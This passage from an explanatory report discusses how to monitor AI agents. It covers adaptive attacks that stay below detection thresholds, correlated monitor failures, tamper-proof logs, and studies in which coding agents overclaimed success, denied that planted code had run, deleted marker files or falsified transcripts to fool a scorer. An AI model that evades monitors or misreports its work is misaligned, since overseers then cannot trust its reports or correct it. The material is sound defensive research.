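Misbehaviour can stay below a threshold for different reasons. The log-file bug does so by accident. The agent doesn't respond to the monitor, so a change to the monitor that would catch the bug today will probably catch it tomorrow. The deletion in hour D was also an accident, but it stayed below the threshold because the monitors didn't measure anything that had gone wrong, so a more sensitive count would not have helped.

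An outside attacker may steer the agent by hiding an instruction in a web page or document. The attacker may also be able to practise on a copy of the monitoring product and keep whichever variant raises no alarm. Recall measured on ordinary attacks is then a poor guide to how many of these attacks the monitor will catch. The tolerance calculation remains useful because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

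In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) showed that an attack can be made to resemble a program's normal behaviour closely enough to pass a detector based on Forrest's system-call sequences. They studied only one attack on one program, and they checked the resulting record against a detector without carrying out the attack on a protected machine. This showed that the risk exists, but not how common or practical such attacks would be.

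Their advice to designers fits the monitoring of agents well. They wanted monitors to cover system-call arguments and failed calls, and profiles of normal behaviour to be as small and precise as possible. A small profile leaves an attacker fewer permitted actions to imitate, which again makes the invoice agent easier to monitor than the coding agent.

The third case is an agent that takes the monitor into account. It may find the limits in a configuration file or infer them from error messages, or its training may have rewarded behaviour that raised no alarm. Unlike an outside attacker, who often has to plan in advance, the agent can respond to each refusal. Staying below a limit is not in itself suspicious. An agent that splits a large test run into smaller batches after hitting a process cap is doing what the cap requires. The behaviour is worrying when the agent avoids a check to do something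 the check was meant to prevent, and a count alone can't show which has happened.

This case is more than hypothetical, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have wanted to fool a scorer. They treated a check on their work as something to get around, though OpenAI's report doesn't show that they adjusted their traffic to avoid an activity alarm.

Researchers have seldom tested monitors against misbehaviour that stays inside the limits or the profile. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt to the detector, so the robustness of the detectors in the other ten is mostly unknown. The simulations by Helm and colleagues didn't test adaptation either, because their bad agents followed a schedule set in advance.

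### Secret limits and limits that auditors can read

Keeping limits secret has some value. An attacker who doesn't know whether the traffic alarm is set at 50 MB or 200 MB is safest staying below 50 MB, which cuts the possible harm by three-quarters even if the true limit is 200 MB. But an agent can detect a limit that blocks actions the first time it runs into it, while an alarm that silently notifies an analyst reveals much less.

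Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker would know how the detector worked and could roughly predict its profile of normal behaviour, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines. They urged designers to publish complete implementations so that others could test them. An AI agent's profile may be harder to predict because it depends on a company's private tasks, but no one seems to have measured how much harder.

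*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that a filter for suspicious wording in an agent's stored notes gave almost no protection once the attacker knew which signals it used. Checking the notes against records of what the agent had actually run blocked all 300 attacks on each of three models. The comparison slightly favours the record check, because the attacker had been adapting to the filter. However, knowing about the record check doesn't help an attacker much if they can't change the records.

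A company can show auditors all its rules in confidence and hide only a few details, such as the location of decoys, from the agents. Random checks are another good compromise, because the company can disclose the rule completely and the agent still can't predict which sessions will be reviewed. Suppose the company announces that reviewers will read 5% of sessions in full, and draws them at random only after they end. If an agent repeats a misbehaviour in 60 sessions, the chance that none of them is reviewed is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Random checks offer little protection against misbehaviour that needs to happen only once.

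### Sensors that fail together

Combining monitors narrows the space in which misbehaviour can go unnoticed, but only if they miss different things. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they always fail on the same sessions, both will miss 20%, and the second has added nothing. For monitors with the same miss rate *q* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the share that gets past both is

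*q*² + *ρ* *q* (1 − *q*)

If two monitors each miss a fraction *q* = 0.2 of misbehaving sessions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% of those sessions, three times the figure for independent monitors. Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 1% of harmless sessions and either can raise an alarm, about 2% of harmless sessions will trigger one.

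Dubey found that two monitors complemented each other well. A language model acting as a judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which false or damaged material had entered the agent's context. The statistical monitor caught all of the latter. Two language models may complement each other less well, even if they come from different companies, since *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models' errors are correlated.

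Monitors can also share a weakness unrelated to their detection methods. A profile and a fixed limit that both read the harness log will both fail if the agent can edit that log. If two sensors on different machines share an administrator password, anyone who steals it can switch off both. A kernel sensor and a cloud audit log under separate accounts are therefore usually a better combination than two sophisticated detectors that read the same data.

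Sensors that fail independently in tests may fail together against an attacker or an agent that looks for what they all miss. The 4% in the example is an average over misbehaviour that wasn't chosen to evade the monitors. Someone who knows about both monitors can try to choose misbehaviour that both will miss every time.

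## When the agent reports its own status

If the invented company had no kernel sensor, it might rely on an hourly status message in which its coding agent reported how many processes it had started. In hour A, the agent could report 120 instead of 520, and neither the fixed limit of 500 nor the profile's threshold of 240 would raise an alarm. Over time, false reports would affect the profile more than the fixed limit, because the profile's baseline for normal activity would also be calculated from them. The agent could misreport unintentionally, since a language model that has lost track of its work can still write a plausible figure.

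### Who writes each record

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that before anyone can check a claim about an agent, they have to name the records that would settle it and who writes them. How far to trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. By that test, the usual sources rank roughly as follows, starting with the one the agent can shape most easily:

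| Source | Written by | How the agent can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports and status messages | The model | It chooses every word |
| "Still working" signals | The model, or a small program on a timer | It can keep them coming while it does something else |
| Harness log | The software around the model | It can disguise a command, or edit the log if it has write access |
| Kernel record | A sensor in the operating system | It has to take over the machine or move its work elsewhere |
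| Network or cloud record | A machine the agent doesn't run on | It has to find another route or get credentials for the log |

The harness log is only partly independent of the agent, because software writes it from material the agent supplies. METR found that the transcripts agents falsified in the Hugging Face case showed a different command from the one the agents had run.

The order also depends on permissions. A cloud log that the agent's own credentials can delete is less trustworthy than a harness log that the company immediately copies to another machine. Some fields within a record are also more reliable than others. A kernel sensor reliably records that a process started, but the agent may have chosen the program's name and could call any script `pytest`. In Zhao's main example, a mail gateway computes a fingerprint of every attachment it delivers, so that field doesn't depend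 on what the agent reports, although the email's subject line would.

### "Still working" signals

Long-running software often sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. If the model writes the signal, a message such as "still fixing the tests" is another self-report. If a separate program sends the signal on a timer, it shows only that this program and its connection work. The signal would look the same if the agent were stuck in a loop or copying a customer database.

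A missing signal is more useful, because it may mean that the agent has crashed, lost its connection or shut down the program that sends the signal. But the monitor has to allow for lost messages. Suppose a signal is due every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm after each missing signal would fire falsely about 14 times a day. An alarm after three missing signals in a row would fire falsely about once in two years, and would take only two minutes longer to fire. Real network faults tend to last for several minutes, so the false alarm rate for three missing signals would be higher in practice.

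*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides evidence about the signals agents send at the end of a task. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks involving email, shopping and payment apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whatever the result, so their message carried no information. In 3,120 runs, the agents wrote no status because they had stopped partway through, so the missing status was informative.

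The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but they still claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a status. If these agents always claim success when they succeed, the claim multiplies the odds of success by only 1 / 0.758, or about 1.3. A task with an even chance of success before the message would have a 57% chance after it. A "fail" message would be nearly conclusive, because on the same assumption the agents write it only after failing. A monitor can therefore give much more weight to a report of failure than to a report of success.

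### False reports in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting was involved in 22.58% of these episodes. For example, an agent claimed that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. The percentage is a share of the problems developers complained about, not of all sessions or status reports, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

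Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per developer message fell, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Some of that growth may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where the share was higher (26.66%) than in code editor sessions (20.36%). Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares disputed claims from this collection with the records of each session. It includes a case only if a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. Of the 339 claims that could be classified, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. The rest misdescribed an observation, credited work or evidence to the wrong thing, or gave a faulty technical explanation. A few claims fell into more than one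 group. All 339 claims were false or unsupported, so the 69.3% is a share of faulty claims and doesn't measure how often agents make them.

Many of the overstated reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the user needed the changes in a different repository. Another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version, an error the researchers classed as misattributed evidence. A monitor that checked only whether the tests and the health check had run would have accepted both reports.

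Yang, He and colleagues also checked a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This is closer to an error rate, but a report with one such claim can be otherwise accurate. The researchers caution that the figure describes only their sample. They took one report per session, all from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and they could not determine whether some claims were true.

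### Tests with independent checks

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, set tasks in which it was easy to establish what the agent had done. Twelve models had to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared their reports with the list of untouched files:

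| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all runs, had misleading reports. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Telling agents to delegate work to helper agents improved their coverage, but the reports on reviews that remained incomplete were still mostly misleading. The researchers deliberately made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not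 be applied to ordinary work.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested whether agents report a security problem they encounter during a routine task. Module shadowing means planting a file with the same name as a trusted code library, so Python loads the planted file instead. The planted code wrote a harmless marker file and then loaded the real library, so the agent's task still worked. Fifteen models each had six trials, and a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

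The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. The agents expressed some awareness of the risk during 46 of those trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 of the 62 final reports. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

Inspecting the files afterwards would also have been unreliable. Agents deleted or overwrote the marker in 10 of the 62 trials, and in another trial an agent saved its own report under the marker's name although the planted code had never run. The study used one simple harness and only six trials per model, so its results are of little use for comparing individual models, but they are good evidence that an agent's final report can't replace an outside record.

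### Error, omission and deception

A false statement can be an honest error. An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know, and deception is an attempt to make the reader believe something false. The records in these studies can show that a statement was false or that a report left something out, but they rarely show what the agent was trying to achieve.

One agent that Yang, He and colleagues studied added four items to a list of six and reported that the list now had 14. This looks like a plain mistake, since the agent had nothing obvious to gain. The denial of 19 executions is more serious, but that agent may not have realised that its routine library calls were loading the planted file. In the file reviews, the agent's own tool results contradicted its claims, so it had the information it needed. But a model can lose track of a long session, so Smyth and colleagues defined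 overclaiming without reference to intent. They suggest that training may have rewarded convincing reports over finished work, but they didn't test this.

Whether an omission is misleading depends partly on what the user asked for. The file-review prompt asked agents to explain the scope, so a report that left out the gap failed to answer the question. The prompt in the module-shadowing trials was one sentence about processing data, so not mentioning the planted file is weaker evidence of concealment, though most users would want to know that unknown code had run on their machine.

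More session data doesn't necessarily show whether an agent meant to deceive. Tang and colleagues could not determine from the conversation what caused nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports. The best evidence of deception comes from agents that write down their aim before acting. METR found such evidence in the Hugging Face case, where agents discussed altering their transcripts to trick the automated scorer. A false claim that a security fix is live does the same damage whether or not the agent meant to deceive, so intent matters less to a company deciding whether to trust a report. It matters more when the company designs its next check, since an agent that intends to deceive may adapt to the check.

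### What self-reports are good for

A self-report can give the purpose of an action, which system records lack. If the agent explained in hour B that it was sending a software build to a customer's new test server, an analyst could check whether that server exists and whether the customer was expecting a build. The explanation helps the analyst investigate the transfer, but it isn't evidence that the transfer was legitimate.

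The text an agent writes during its work can also be more informative than its final report. In the module-shadowing study, a monitor that read all of this text would have found a sign of trouble in 46 of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, compared with 13 trials for the final reports. Some of these signs appeared only after the code had run, so they would have been more useful for investigating the incident than for preventing it.

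An agent's admission that its work is incomplete is valuable even when the work is poor. The agents that admitted an incomplete file review missed 77% of the planted defects, a higher share than the agents that falsely claimed to have finished. But the users of the agents that admitted it knew that someone still had to read the remaining files. A company that punishes every admission with extra scrutiny and lets confident reports through is doing the reverse of what it should.

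### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

To protect a record from the agent, the sensor has to run with permissions the agent lacks and send each entry to another machine immediately. The account that delivers the entries should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. If the agent takes over the machine it runs on, it can stop or falsify later entries, but it can't rewrite earlier ones. A sudden stop leaves a gap, which the monitor can treat like any other missing signal.

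A hash chain makes changes to old entries easier to detect. For each entry *e*ᵢ, the logging software computes a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Changing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute them, so Zhao's method requires another party to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison.

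Even a perfect chain doesn't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao therefore separates integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. If every outgoing email has to pass through a gateway, the auditor can compare the gateway's record of deliveries with the agent's log. A delivery missing from the agent's log suggests that an action went unlogged. If a logged email is missing from the gateway's record, that suggests the agent never sent it or sent it by another route.

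Signing a record also doesn't make its contents true. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system that ties each claim in an agent's answer to the exact source text and the step that produced it. But the system relies on the software that runs the agent and logs its observations, and it seals the trace only after the agent has answered, so if an agent falsified a tool result during the run, the system would seal the false result along with the genuine ones. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) compares the records with a committed set to show where evidence is missing. It reproduced a manual audit on 1,392 old records, and it gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient.

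### Tying events to the right agent

A tamper-proof record of a suspicious connection has limited use if nobody can tell which agent caused it. AgentSight's matching by process and time fails when the harm happens later and comes from an unrelated process. *AgentLoupe* describes an attacker who gets an agent to install an hourly scheduled job. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the job, which gives the attacker control of a command shell. The agent may have finished long before, and the scheduler is not one of its child processes.

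AgentLoupe's kernel labels follow the files instead. The thread that sends a new prompt to the model gets a label, which then spreads in four steps:

1. A process passes its label on to any process it starts.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file picks up the label.
4. A process that makes a network connection passes its label to the connection.

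In the example, the scheduler picks up the label from the job file, so the later connection can be traced to the exchange with the model that created the job. If labels spread without limit, they would cover most of the machine and mean little. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and keeps a link to the old one.

In staged tests, it correctly traced the scheduled attack and a second attack in which one session planted an instruction in a file and a later session carried it out. It added 4.5% to 8% to the running time of three ordinary tasks. But the researchers didn't measure how often it attaches a label to the wrong event or loses one, and two staged attacks can't show how reliable it would be on a busy machine. The labels also exist only in the kernel's memory, so a company still needs to give each agent its own account to trace requests in a cloud log.

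### Comparing the report with the record

Loris Degioanni of Sysdig, quoted by Help Net Security, says that when an agent's report and its actions disagree, "you have a detection". A monitor has to compare specific claims with specific events rather than raw counts, because processes normally outnumber logged actions. Sysdig has observed a ratio of about seven to one, but this is a vendor's figure with no published sample or method, so it can't serve as a standard.

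Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor first makes the claim precise: before the agent sent any external email with an attachment in March, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, but the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether it met the requirement. To support the claim, the auditor would have to account for every email it covers.

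The same method works for statements that the invented company's coding agent might make about its four hours:

| Hour | Agent's report | Independent record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I ran the full test suite" | The kernel sensor recorded the test programs among the 520 processes | Consistent |
| B | "I uploaded nothing" | The gateway recorded 60 MB to an unfamiliar host | Contradicted |
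| C | "I did not read the production key" | The kernel sensor recorded one read | Contradicted |
| D | "I deleted the three test accounts" | The database log lists 4471, 4472 and 4473 | Contradicted, if the monitor can look up which accounts were for testing |

If the agent had truthfully reported the upload in hour B or the key access in hour C, the comparison would have raised no alarm. It detects only false reports, so the company would still need its limits or its profile to detect forbidden acts.

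Language models can do some of the comparing. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that lists the checkable claims in a report and looks for support in the earlier part of the session. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The detector's underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The detector's figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported and that it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the rest. If only 2% of claims were false or unsupported, fewer than half its alarms would be correct. The detector relies on the session transcript, so it would miss anything the agent had falsified there and anything that happened outside it.

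Advani's results for language models are much worse. Five models, all now fairly old, read customer-service conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. None scored above 0.65 AUROC at distinguishing false successes from real ones, because they gave too much credit to confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it relied on wording, which an agent could change.

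Where possible, a monitor should check the result directly. If an agent says it has issued a refund, a query to the payments database is better evidence than any reading of the conversation. Agents' reports may also be more honest where such checks are possible. In Advani's data, false claims of success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only group of tasks with this kind of check, so something else about it could explain the difference.
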